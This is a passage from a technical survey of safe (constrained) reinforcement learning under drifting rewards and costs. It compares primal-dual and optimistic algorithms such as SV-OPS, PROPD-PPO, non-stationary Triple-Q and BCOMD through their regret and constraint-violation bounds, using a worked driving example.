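The identity also explains how the theorem can allow any number of reward changes. If λ starts at 0, the net violation over the whole run is at most the final λ divided by η. If λ also never exceeds a constant and η is of order 1/√T, the net violation is of order √T. λ has to fall before it can climb a second time, and during the fall the agent's cost stays below the limit by as much in total as it exceeded the limit during the climb.

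No such bound applies to positive violation. Suppose the reward of slow alternates between 0.4 and 0.1, and the multiplier settles after every switch. Each full cycle has a net violation of zero, and the agent earns 27 − 18 = 9 more than the best safe policies. But each cycle contains at least 30 units of positive violation, so ten cycles in 10,000 episodes add up to at least 300. If the cycles keep the same length in a longer run, positive violation grows in proportion to T.

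### What a larger step size buys

With η = 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same reward change causes only 3 units of net violation. But a larger η increases the term 4ηH²T in the regret bound of Qiu and colleagues. For one-step episodes and T = 10,000, this term is 400 when η = 0.01 and 4,000 when η = 0.1. The latter is 0.4 per episode, most of the best safe policy's reward of 0.58. This is an upper limit rather than a prediction, but it shows why the proof needs a small η. Choosing η of order 1/√T keeps both this term and λ/η at order √T.

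A policy that changes gradually also makes the multiplier overshoot. After the reward change, the share of fast grows as long as λ is below 0.9. When λ reaches 0.9, the two actions tie and the share stops growing at about 45%. Cost is still above the threshold at that share, so λ keeps rising. For small steps, the updates of Qiu and colleagues would raise λ to about 1.2 before it started to fall. The first swing would contain about 60 units of positive violation, twice what the change in the optimal multiplier requires. Making η ten times larger would cut this to 6, but swings would occur about three times as often, so positive violation over a long run would fall by a factor of about three.

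Neural-network methods have the same difficulty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly cautious. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes violations during training to oscillation and overshoot, and adds control terms that speed up the multiplier's response and damp its oscillations.

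The step size also matters in very large state spaces. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) assumes that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a known list of d features, so its bounds don't depend on the number of states. The agent gets full feedback on rewards but sees costs only along its path. Regret and net violation grow at most as T^(3/4) over T episodes. For 10,000 episodes, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100.

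Most of that violation bound comes from the identity. The multiplier stays below order H²/γ, where γ is the Slater margin, and η is 1/(H²T^(3/4)), so one climb from zero can add up to order H⁴T^(3/4)/γ to the violation. The algorithm resets the multiplier to zero whenever its data have grown enough, and the multiplier can then climb again. This happens roughly dH times, up to logarithmic factors. In a job-scheduling simulation with 100,000 episodes and ten random seeds, Yu and colleagues found that net violation rose rapidly at first and eventually returned to zero. Whether √T is possible in this setting is still open.

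### Putting the safety limit into the set of policies

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, keep the fixed cost distribution but reject net violation as a measure of safety. They give the learner only bandit feedback. They consider three requirements on expected cost: positive violation that grows slower than T, no violation in any episode, and positive violation that stays below a constant however long the run.

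For sublinear positive violation, the agent needs to know nothing in advance, and the problem only needs to have some safe policy. The algorithm, SV-OPS, has no multiplier. It estimates the cost of every state-action pair and subtracts a confidence width of

√(4 ln(TSAm/δ) / N),

where m is the number of constraints and δ the allowed probability of error. It may then use any policy whose cost meets the threshold under these optimistic estimates and some plausible transition model. Within this set, it shifts gradually towards policies with higher estimated reward. Bandit feedback makes those reward estimates harder. In the papers' loss form, the agent divides each observed loss by slightly more than the highest plausible probability of visiting that state and action, and enters zero for everything it did not visit. A rarely visited pair therefore gets a large weight when the agent does see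 it.

With high probability, the optimistic set always contains every truly safe policy. The comparator is therefore available, which keeps regret at order HS√(AT). Violations come only from estimation errors, which shrink as 1/√N, and total violation is also of order HS√(AT). These bounds match those of Qiu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, but they need less feedback, do not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and do not depend on the Slater margin.

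A reward change does not alter what such an agent knows about costs, so the agent has no penalty weight to relearn. Violations can still increase if the new reward favors an action whose cost the agent has rarely measured, but the total stays within the bound. The confidence widths are large in practice, however. In a driving run of 20,000 episodes with δ = 5%, for example, SV-OPS would still allow a fast share of about 41% after 3,000 fast and 7,000 slow trips, although the true limit is 30%.

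### No violation in any episode

To satisfy the threshold from the first episode, the agent must start with a policy that it knows is strictly safe, and must know that policy's expected costs. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof by Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) that without this knowledge, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and achieve sublinear regret, even in problems with a single state. Stradi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

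Their algorithm for this case, S-OPS, takes the policy that SV-OPS would choose and computes a pessimistic upper bound w on its cost. If w exceeds the threshold, the agent plays the known safe policy, whose cost is β, with probability

b = (w − α)/(w − β),

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most bβ + (1 − b)w = α. In the first episode of the driving task, w is 1 and slow has a cost of 0, so b = 0.7. Even if the new policy always drives fast, the mixture costs only 0.3. If slow cost 0.2, b would be 0.875, and the agent could try the new policy in only 12.5% of episodes. A small margin thus slows down learning from the start.

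Let d = α − β be the margin of the known policy. The original regret bound grows as √T/d² when d is below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove √T/d for the same algorithm, and need only upper bounds on the safe policy's costs. For d = 0.1, the factor falls from 100 to 10. Their improvement comes from the mixing rule, which can be rearranged to

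b ≤ (1 − b)(w − α)/d.

The earlier proof bounded w − α as if the agent played the new policy every time, and then needed a further factor of up to H/d because the agent might play it rarely. Zuo and Stradi keep the weight 1 − b. When the agent rarely plays a policy, it learns little about that policy's cost, but that uncertainty also adds little to the bound.

If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one, it has to violate the constraints while it searches. CV-OPS, the third algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, runs two opposing learners. One chooses policies to reduce violation, and the other puts weight on the constraint hardest to satisfy. Once the accumulated slack is clearly larger than the possible errors, the agent takes a random mixture of all policies played so far as its safe policy and switches to S-OPS. With high probability, the mixture's margin is at least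 half the Slater margin ρ.

Positive violation then stays below a constant of order 1/ρ⁴, but the constant is very large because the bound on the length of the search raises a sum of several terms to the fourth power. In a one-step task with ρ = 0.3 and δ = 5%, this bound exceeds 100 million episodes even with the two learners' regret constants set to zero. The search may well end much sooner, but the guarantee is of little use for a run of 10,000 episodes.

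### Known margin and best possible margin

Stradi and colleagues also prove that the Slater margin must appear in the regret once violations have to stay below order √T. Zuo and Stradi explain why with two tasks. The most rewarding action has a safety cost exactly at the threshold in one task and about 1/√T above it in the other, a difference too small to detect reliably in T episodes. To be safe in the second task, the agent must use a safer action with probability of about 1/(ρ√T), and it must do the same in the first, where this is unnecessary. Over T episodes, the lost return is of order √T/ρ. SV-OPS avoids the 1/ρ factor because it may accumulate violations of order √T.

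The known policy's margin d can be much smaller than ρ. If the driver knows only that driving fast on 20% of trips is safe, d is 0.1, although always driving slowly would give a margin of 0.3. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is testing. To stay safe, it mixes that policy with the known one. The search ends when either the known margin or the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ. The agent then runs S-OPS with the better policy.

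The search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, and total regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), with no violation in any episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total in the driving example with T = 10,000 is about 367, of which the search contributes about 33, compared with √T/d = 1,000 for S-OPS.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. For the search term, they use two tasks that swap the costs of two rewarding actions. A policy that is safe in both tasks can give these actions a probability of only about d/ρ, and each trial of them gives information of order ρ², so the agent needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell which task it faces. However, the proof uses one-step episodes and three actions, so it does not show that the dependence on the number of states is optimal. The full search term is H²S³A/(dρ), or 10⁹/(dρ) for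 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions.

| Algorithm | Feedback | What the agent needs | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | full | bounded optimal multipliers | net, √T | √T |
| SV-OPS | bandit | some safe policy exists | positive, √T | √T |
| CV-OPS | bandit | a strictly safe policy exists | positive, 1/ρ⁴ | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |
| S-OPS | bandit | a known safe policy with margin d | none | √T/d |
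| MA-OPS | bandit | a known safe policy with margin d | none | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

The table omits logarithms and the size of the task, and assumes margins of at most 1.

None of these guarantees hold if the cost distribution changes, and the methods that handle reward changes best can then do worst. Suppose the cost of slow rises to 0.2 halfway through the run of 20,000 driving episodes. SV-OPS averages over all past trips, so its estimate reaches only 0.1 after another 7,000 slow trips. With the confidence widths, it would still allow about 30% fast trips, although the new limit is 12.5%. At 30% fast, the violations in the second half total 1,400 units. A multiplier with η = 0.01 would need 15 units of net violation to reach the value required by the new cost.

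## 2022 to 2023: rewards and costs that drift by a limited amount

An agent that averages over all its past data reacts too slowly when costs change, so it must eventually discard old data. In work first circulated in 2022, Ding and Lavaei built an algorithm that does this and gave the first guarantees for CMDPs in which rewards, costs and transitions all change. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, developed alternatives that use less memory and, in one version, need no advance estimate of how much the task will change. Both groups compare the agent with the best safe policy of each episode (dynamic regret), which avoids the impossibility result of 2009. Both also count net violation.

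### Adding up the changes

The variation budget B is the sum of three totals, one each for rewards, costs and transitions:

Σₜ Σₕ max |rₜ₊₁,ₕ(s,a) − rₜ,ₕ(s,a)|

Σₜ Σₕ max |cₜ₊₁,ₕ(s,a) − cₜ,ₕ(s,a)|

Σₜ Σₕ max Σ_s′ |Pₜ₊₁,ₕ(s′|s,a) − Pₜ,ₕ(s′|s,a)|

Each maximum runs over all states and actions, so a change in one action counts as much as an equal change in all of them. This is the definition of Wei and colleagues. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a budget for tasks without constraints. Ding and Lavaei measure the distances slightly differently and also need a second budget, B*, which adds up how far the best safe policy moves. For the driving task and the trip example, the two budgets are:

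| Change | Added to B | Added to B* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of slow falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cost of slow rises from 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Reward of slow rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reward of slow rises from 0.99 to 1.01, with no cost | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Chance of reaching the town rises from 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the best share of fast falls from 30% to 12.5% and the share of slow rises by the same amount, so the total change is 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.35. A run of the driving task with the first three changes has B = 0.8 and B* = 0.35, whether it lasts a thousand episodes or a million. A new threshold can add to B*, but it does not add to B because Ding and Lavaei assume the agent knows each threshold.

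With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, one abrupt switch adds at most H to the reward total, H to the cost total and 2H to the transition total. A ten-step task with three switches therefore has a budget of at most 120. Slow drift counts too, so 500 changes of 0.001 add as much as one jump of 0.5. A change that later reverses counts twice. If a task alternates between two versions in every episode, its budget is proportional to T and none of the guarantees below are useful.

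### The price of starting again

Suppose an agent discards its data every L episodes. Learning a task from scratch costs it roughly √L in return each time, and it does this T/L times, for a total of T/√L. Between restarts, its estimates can be wrong by as much as the task has changed since the last one. That error can affect all L episodes, so the total loss from outdated data is at most about L × B. The two losses are equal when

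L = (T/B)^(2/3),

and each is then B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With a million episodes and B = 1, the agent restarts every 10,000 episodes and each loss is 10,000. With B = 8, it restarts every 2,500 episodes and each loss is 20,000. On a task that never changes, the agent could keep all its data, and each loss would be only about √T = 1,000. Wei and colleagues note that results for tasks without constraints worsen in the same way, from √T to T^(2/3).

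Periodic restarts are especially wasteful when a task has only a few abrupt switches. If the only change came halfway through the million episodes and the agent knew when, it could restart once and lose about 2√500,000, or 1,400. With a fixed schedule, it restarts about a hundred times, and almost every restart discards data that was still good.

### Ding and Lavaei's algorithm, line by line

Ding and Lavaei's algorithm is called Periodically Restarted Optimistic Primal-Dual Proximal Policy Optimization (PROPD-PPO). The agent gets bandit feedback and knows the variation budgets, or upper bounds on them, in advance.

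At the start of an episode, the agent updates its policy by multiplying the probability of each action by

exp(ν (Q_R(s,a) − λ Q_C(s,a)))

and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Q_R and Q_C are its estimates of the total reward and cost still to come if it takes action a in state s, and ν is a step size. In the driving task this is essentially the update of Qiu and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, with ν in place of 1/√T.

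Every L episodes, the agent resets the policy to equal probabilities for all actions. Without this reset, an action that was worse for a long time could take just as long to become likely again after it improved. For example, if driving slowly is better by 0.1 for 10,000 episodes and ν is 0.01, the odds of driving fast shrink by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If driving fast then becomes better by 0.1, the agent needs another 10,000 episodes to restore the original odds. Earlier methods mixed a little of the uniform policy into every update, but Ding and Lavaei's proof makes this mixing unnecessary.

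A reset can also cause violations, though. In the driving task, it makes the agent drive fast 50% of the time when the limit is 30%. Even if λ is at its correct value of 0.6, it has to rise above 0.6 to bring that share down. For a million episodes, a margin of 0.3 and combined budgets of 1, the theorem prescribes step sizes of ν = 0.003 and 0.001 for the multiplier. With these settings, the first swing adds about 230 units of positive violation. The agent later offsets much of this by driving fast less often than the limit allows, so little of it remains in the net violation.

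After the episode, the agent updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + η (C̃ − α − ξλ),

where C̃ is its estimate of the policy's cost and ξ is a regularisation parameter. It then raises λ to zero if the result is negative and lowers it to a cap if one applies. The term ξλ pulls the multiplier back towards zero, so a constant excess cost of e makes λ settle at e/ξ instead of rising forever.

Regularisation can also make the agent permanently violate the constraint by a small amount. In a fixed driving task, the policy stops changing when λ is 0.6, and λ then stays at 0.6 only if cost exceeds the threshold by 0.6ξ per episode. With ξ = 0.002, this adds up to 1,200 units over a million episodes.

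Finally, the agent re-estimates rewards, costs and transitions from the data since the last evaluation restart, which happens every W episodes. Optimism bonuses make rarely tried actions look better than estimated. The restart periods L and W can differ a lot. In a task with 100 states, 10 actions, a million episodes and budgets of about 1, the theorem for a known margin gives an L of roughly 10,000 but a W of about 460,000. A large task needs a lot of data for its estimates, so the agent keeps its data much longer than its policy.

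Neither kind of restart resets the multiplier, so a change in reward can still cause violations, as it did for the 2020 algorithm.

### Two alternative assumptions

Ding and Lavaei's guarantees hold under either of two assumptions about the constraints.

In one version, the agent knows in advance how much costs and transitions will change between restarts (the local budgets), and every episode has some safe policy, possibly with no margin. The multiplier then has no cap, so ξ must be positive. A very large λ would magnify any overestimate of cost, so the agent lowers its cost estimates by the local budget. This helps the proof but makes the agent less cautious. If costs change by 0.2 during a period of 10,000 episodes, an estimate that is 0.2 too low could leave up to 2,000 units of violation undetected. Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for energy systems and supply chains, where demand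 forecasts are usually available, and for tasks in which only the rewards change, such as avoiding collisions in a maze with a moving target.

In the other version, the agent knows a Slater margin γ that holds in every episode. It caps λ at 2H/γ (twice the upper limit on the optimal multipliers), sets ξ to zero, and needs no local budgets. But γ must be the smallest margin of the whole run. If the cost of slow will rise to 0.2 at some point, the agent must use γ = 0.1 from the first episode, even though the margin is 0.3 until then.

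With local budgets, the algorithm's settings also determine how it trades regret against violations. For tasks with finitely many states, Ding and Lavaei prove that

regret grows as T^((1+κ)/2) and net violation as T^((2−κ)/2),

where the designer chooses κ between 1/3 and 1/2. (The paper writes ρ for κ and M for T.) For a million episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms, budgets and the size of the task, the bounds are:

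| Version | Regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|
| Local budgets, κ = 1/3 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Local budgets, κ = 2/5 | 15,800 | 63,100 |
| Local budgets, κ = 1/2 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| Known margin, γ = 0.3 | 33,300 | 33,300 |
| Known margin, γ = 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The two exponents always add up to 3/2, so cutting one bound by a factor of ten raises the other by the same factor. This tradeoff comes from the policy's step size ν. A smaller κ gives a larger ν, so the policy adapts to changes faster and regret falls. But the proof requires ξ to be at least about νH² to control the effect of a large multiplier, and a larger ξ means more lasting violation. In the fixed driving task, moving from κ = 1/2 to κ = 1/3 raises ξ from 0.002 to 0.02 and the lasting violation from 1,200 to 12,000 units.

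κ = 1/2 seems the sensible choice for a safety limit, because at κ = 1/3 the bound allows an average excess of 0.1 per episode, which is a third of the threshold in the driving task.

With a known margin γ, regret and violation both grow as T^(2/3)/γ. This rate is better, but in one-step episodes γ must be above about 0.32 for the violation bound to be smaller than the one for κ = 1/2 after a million episodes. The bounds with a known margin also grow faster with episode length, as H^(5/2) compared with H^(5/3) for local budgets. For tasks with infinitely many states whose transitions are linear in known features, regret and violation grow as T^(3/4) in both versions. This rate does not depend on κ, because errors in evaluating the policy are the largest term in the bounds.

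With local budgets, the factors omitted from both bounds include S^(2/3) A^(1/3) H^(5/3), which is about 2,150 for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. Even at κ = 1/3 and with combined budgets of 1, the regret bound for a problem of this size exceeds the highest possible total return until the run reaches ten million episodes.

### Two tables and a queue

Ding and Lavaei's agent estimates a model of the task and plans with it. Wei and colleagues instead adapt Triple-Q, a form of Q-learning for fixed CMDPs. Their agent keeps one table with the estimated future reward of every action, another with the estimated future cost, and a virtual queue Z that records excess cost. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities, so its memory grows as HSA rather than HS²A. With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and H = 10 steps, that is 10,000 entries instead of a million.

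Non-stationary Triple-Q divides the run into frames of T^(3/5)/B^(2/3) episodes. During a frame, the agent always takes the action with the highest value of

Q_R(s,a) − λ Q_C(s,a), with λ = Z / (T^(1/5) B^(1/3)).

It updates both tables after every step. At the end of the frame it resets them to optimistic starting values and changes the queue to

Z ← max(0, Z + C̄ − α + ε),

where C̄ is the average estimated cost of the frame and ε tightens the constraint. The queue itself carries over to the next frame.

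For a million episodes and B = 1, a frame has about 4,000 episodes and λ is Z/15.8, so the multiplier changes very slowly. When the reward for driving slowly falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the multiplier has to rise by 0.3, which means Z has to rise by 4.75. Leaving ε and estimation errors aside, an agent that drives fast all the time raises Z by 0.7 per frame, so this takes seven frames, or about 28,000 episodes. The required net violation is about 19,000 units, compared with only 300 units for a multiplier with a step size of 1/√T.

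Triple-Q also picks a single action in each state, the feature of Q-learning that Ding and Lavaei warned about. To drive fast on 30% of trips, it has to alternate between fast and slow trips. Over a million episodes, this adds up to 210,000 units of positive violation, even if net violation is zero.

To allow for drift, the agent adds 2Hb̃ to its reward estimates and makes its cost estimates more optimistic by the same amount, where b̃ is an upper bound on the change within any one frame. The theorem assumes that b̃ times the number of frames is at most B. With a million episodes and B = 1, there are about 250 frames, so the change within each frame can be at most 0.004. The theorem therefore covers gradual drift but not a jump of 0.2 in the cost of slow. A larger B does not help, because a B large enough to cover such a jump makes the regret bound larger than T.

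Under this assumption, regret grows at most as H⁴√(SA) B^(1/3) T^(4/5). Wei and colleagues note that the power of T is no worse than for the original Triple-Q on a fixed task. The original already worked in frames, so the additional resets do not change the rate.

The second algorithm, for rewards, costs and transitions that are linear in d known features, does not need b̃. It randomises its actions and caps the multiplier at 2H/γ, and its regret grows as T^(3/4). A task with finitely many states is a special case with d = SA, so this algorithm also handles abrupt switches in such tasks, but it needs more memory and computation.

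### When "zero violation" begins

Wei and colleagues prove zero constraint violation for both algorithms when T is large enough. This guarantee is for expected net violation, so an individual run can still end above the limit.

The proof relies on the tightened threshold α − ε. If the agent aims slightly below the real limit in every episode, it builds up as much as εT of slack over the run, which can offset violations during learning. The tightening reduces return only slightly, because mixing the best safe policy with the safest policy, putting weight ε/γ on the latter, lowers cost by at least ε and return by at most Hε/γ. In the driving task, the actual loss is only 0.6ε per episode.

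But ε has to be large enough to pay for all the errors that the proof allows:

ε = 8 √(SAH⁶ι³) B^(1/3) / T^(1/5), with ι = 128 log(√(2SAH) T).

The theorem needs T to be large enough that ε is at most half the Slater margin. With B = 1, this means

T ≥ (16 √(SAH⁶ι³) / γ)⁵.

The driving task is about as small as a CMDP can be, with one state, two actions and one step. Even so, the condition requires about 10⁴⁰ episodes when γ = 0.3, which is far too many to run in practice.

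After a million episodes, the formula gives an ε of about 57,000, although no episode can cost more than 1. The tightened constraint would be impossible to satisfy, the queue would grow in every frame, and the reward would soon have almost no influence on the agent's choices. In practice an engineer would have to choose a much smaller ε by experiment, and the theorem would not cover that choice. The result is best read as showing that, over very long runs, the reduction in violations from tightening grows faster than the violations from learning.

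### Guessing the budget

The designer needs the budget B to set the frame length but will rarely know B. Ding and Lavaei left the case of an unknown budget open. Wei and colleagues address it with an outer bandit, a second learning algorithm that chooses among guesses for B. They divide a run of T episodes into blocks of T^(5/9) episodes. For each block, the outer bandit picks a guess from a list in which each entry is about 2.7 times the previous one, and a fresh copy of Triple-Q runs with that guess. For a million episodes, there are about 460 blocks of about 2,150 episodes each, and the list contains roughly nine guesses.

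Without constraints, the outer bandit can score each guess by the reward earned in its block. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) uses such a bandit to adapt to an unknown budget. With constraints, a guess that leads to unsafe behaviour may earn more reward, so the bandit would learn to choose it. Scoring unsafe blocks as zero is not enough, because a slight violation would then count the same as a large one.

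Wei and colleagues therefore score reward and safety together. They measure safety by a utility, which for the driving task can be 1 minus the cost. Let R be the total reward of a block and U its total utility. The score is

U / T^(1/9) if the block violates the constraint, and

R + U / T^(1/9) if it does not.

For a million episodes, utility has a weight of about 0.215. The table compares the scoring rules for four blocks of the driving task, with all values as per-episode averages.

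| Share of fast | Cost | Reward alone | Zero if unsafe | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 32% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Ranking by reward alone puts the least safe block first. The joint score ranks both safe blocks above both unsafe ones, prefers the more rewarding of the safe blocks, and distinguishes a small violation from a large one. However, a block just over the threshold, with an average cost of 0.301, loses its entire reward from the score, even if the excess was due to chance. The score also uses the block's total, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the same block.

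Not knowing B raises the regret from order T^(4/5) to order T^(8/9). For a million episodes, that is an increase from about 63,000 to about 215,000, ignoring constants. The exponent 8/9 comes from balancing three losses. Restarting Triple-Q every W episodes gives a regret of T/W^(1/5), which is T^(8/9) for W = T^(5/9). Giving utility a weight of T^(−1/9) can reduce reward by up to T^(8/9). A lower weight would shrink that loss but slow the bandit in learning which guesses are safe, and the utility lost during this learning is also of order T^(8/9).

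Each block also starts with an empty queue, so the agent must relearn the multiplier about 460 times. Expected net violation is again zero for large enough T, but the condition on T has a ninth power instead of a fifth. For the driving task, this condition requires more than 10⁷⁹ episodes if its unspecified constant is 1.

For linear CMDPs, Wei and colleagues also give an outer bandit with its own multiplier, Y. It scores each block by R + YU, where R is the block's reward and U its utility, and raises Y after blocks with too little utility. The score therefore no longer jumps when utility crosses the threshold. Regret and violation then both grow as T^(3/4), so not knowing the budget no longer worsens the rate.

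### A grid world that drifts slowly

Wei and colleagues tested Non-stationary Triple-Q in a simulated grid world. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and up to 0.1 at other locations, depending on how close they are to it. Hitting an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, and the cost threshold is 5 per episode. The rewards and costs of each location change by 0.1/T per episode. A move initially goes as intended with probability 0.95, which increases by 0.1/T per episode.

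Averaged over ten trials, Non-stationary Triple-Q quickly learned a good policy and kept its cost below the threshold. The original Triple-Q, which assumes a fixed task, and a method for changing tasks that ignores constraints both exceeded the threshold.

The test is mild. Rewards and costs change by at most 0.1 over the whole run, with no abrupt switch, and the agent's moves become more reliable, which should make obstacles easier to avoid. The method without constraints unsurprisingly exceeded the limit, so only the comparison with the original Triple-Q is informative. The results are also averages over trials, which can stay below 5 even if some trials exceed it.

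### Single-state problems in 2026

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) obtains much better rates for problems with a single state. In each episode the agent chooses one of n actions and sees only that action's reward and cost. An adversary chooses all rewards and costs in advance, and some fixed mixture of actions must be safe by a positive margin in every episode.

Si Salem criticises restarts and sliding windows because the designer must choose a schedule before knowing how the task will change. Si Salem's algorithm, BCOMD, has no restarts. It multiplies action probabilities by exponential factors, much like PROPD-PPO, but keeps every probability at or above a minimum of order 1/√T. The agent therefore keeps collecting data about an action that has been bad for a long time, and the action's probability can rise again fairly quickly.

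Let P, the single-state version of B*, be the total distance that the best safe mixture moves over the run. If the agent knows P, regret grows at most as √(PT) and expected net violation at most as √T. With a million episodes and P = 1, both bounds are 1,000 before constants. The violation bound follows from a bound on the multiplier, as it did for the 2020 algorithm, and the constants are again large. For two actions and a margin of 0.3, the proof bounds violation by about 155,000 × √T, which is too large to be informative for a run of a million episodes.

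The theorem also states a second regret bound, V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V counts only changes in rewards. This bound can't hold for arbitrary costs. Suppose two roads each give a reward of 1, and a coin toss in every episode gives one road a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0. Staying at home has no reward and no cost, and the threshold is 0.3. The comparator always takes the road with no cost and earns T. The agent can't predict the coin, so either road costs it 0.5 on average, and it must stay at home in 40% of episodes to meet the limit. Its regret is 0.4T, although V is zero because rewards never change. The bound √(PT) is consistent with this example because the comparator keeps switching roads, so P grows in proportion to T.

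A second algorithm, MBCOMD, does not need P as an input. It runs several copies of BCOMD with different settings and learns how much weight to give each. It also restarts repeatedly, with each phase twice as long as the last. Violation still grows as √T, but regret rises to √P · T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes and P = 1.

In a simulation with 25 actions and six abrupt shifts, BCOMD had lower losses and lower violation than a method with windowed restarts. Si Salem tuned both methods by grid search and showed the best settings, so the experiment does not test how BCOMD performs without tuning.

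Whether similar rates are possible for full CMDPs with drifting transitions is an open question. In their 2026 work on single-state problems, Stradi and colleagues consider unknown costs to be handled in essentially the same way with and without states. Drifting transitions are probably harder to handle. In a single-state problem, the agent knows the probability with which it chose each action, and BCOMD divides every observation by that probability to correct for actions it rarely takes. In a CMDP, it would also need the probability of reaching each state, which changes as the transitions drift. Wei and colleagues ask whether their bounds can be tightened and whether a general method could adapt any CMDP algorithm to an unknown budget. None of the theorems by Wei and colleagues, Ding and Lavaei, or Si Salem bound positive violation.

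## 2023 to 2025: costs that may change without limit

The algorithms in this section work without a variation budget. An adversary may choose the costs of every episode, even in response to the agent's earlier actions, while the transition probabilities stay fixed but unknown. The 2009 impossibility result implies that no algorithm can both match the best policy that is safe on average and keep net violation sublinear. Researchers have therefore proved one of two weaker guarantees. The agent earns either a fixed share of that policy's return or nearly as much as the best fixed policy that is safe in every episode.

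### One algorithm for random and adversarial costs

Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, gave the first guarantees for CMDPs with adversarial costs. Stradi, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in CMDPs*, published the conference version. Their algorithm, PDGD-OPS, runs in the same way whether the costs come from a fixed distribution or from an adversary. The agent gets full feedback, and after each episode it updates its occupancy measure q and its multiplier λ:

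q ← Π[q − ηₜ (λ cₜ − rₜ)]

λ ← λ + η (Cₜ(q) − α), kept between 0 and T^(1/4).

Π maps its input to the nearest occupancy measure that is consistent with some plausible transition model. The step size ηₜ shrinks once the multiplier has been large, so that a large weight on cost doesn't cause large swings in the policy.

With random costs, regret and net violation both grow as √T/ρ², even if an adversary sets the rewards. Here ρ is the Slater margin. With adversarial costs, ρ is the margin that a single policy can keep in every episode. Net violation still has the same bound, and the agent earns a ρ-dependent fraction of the comparator's return.

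Earlier algorithms for single-state problems needed ρ as an input to cap the multiplier λ. PDGD-OPS does not, because both of its updates have low regret over every stretch of consecutive episodes, not just over the whole run. Suppose λ stays above 2H/ρ for a long stretch. The safest policy would then have a Lagrangian of at least λρ, which is more than 2H, in each of those episodes, and an agent with low regret over the stretch must come close to that. But the multiplier update also has low regret over the stretch, so the agent's Lagrangian can't be much higher than it would have been at λ = 0, where it is just the return and is at most H. These requirements conflict, so the stretch can't be long. Since λ moves in small steps, it can't get far above 2H/ρ in a short stretch. With a single constraint, the proof shows that λ stays below 20H²/ρ².

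For the driving task with a margin of 0.3, this ceiling is 222, although the optimal multiplier is only 0.6. The argument also holds only for runs of at least (20H²/ρ²)⁴ episodes, or about 2.4 billion for this task. In shorter runs, the fixed cap of T^(1/4) limits the multiplier. Regret and violation then grow as T^(3/4) if costs are random, but the theorem for adversarial costs does not apply.

### Where the margin enters the share

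As in single-state problems, the share comes from mixing the comparator with the safest policy so that the result is safe in every episode. In a CMDP the comparator can exceed the threshold by as much as H in one episode, so its weight in the mixture can be at most ρ/(H + ρ). The agent never has to play this mixture. Three steps connect its return to the mixture's:

1. The policy update has low regret, so the agent's total Lagrangian is at least the mixture's, minus a term of order √T.
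2. The mixture never exceeds the threshold, so its penalty is never positive and its Lagrangian is at least its return.
3. The multiplier update does nearly as well as a multiplier fixed at zero, so the penalties the agent has paid sum to no less than a small negative number. Its return is therefore at least its total Lagrangian, up to another term of order √T.

The agent thus earns at least as much as the mixture, up to terms of order √T/ρ². If rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least ρ/(H + ρ) of the comparator's return. With ten steps (H = 10) and a margin of ρ = 2, this is 2/12, or about 17%.

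The conference version gives the share as ρ/(1 + ρ), which would be 67% in this example. Its proof assumes that the comparator exceeds the threshold by at most 1 per episode, but the excess can add up over the ten steps, so a mixture with a weight of 2/3 on the comparator could overshoot the threshold by 6. An August 2024 revision by Germano and colleagues puts the episode length in the denominator of the share.

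The guarantee as stated can be very weak. Suppose *slow* costs 0 in the first half of a long run of the driving task and 0.2 in the second. The margin is then 0.1, and the best policy that is safe on average earns 0.533 per episode. The guaranteed share is 0.1/1.1, or 9%, which is 0.048 per episode, while an agent that always drove slowly would earn 0.4. The proof shows a higher reward than the stated guarantee because the mixture also earns the safest policy's reward. The mixture's total is 0.41, almost all of it from driving slowly.

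### Feedback from one path

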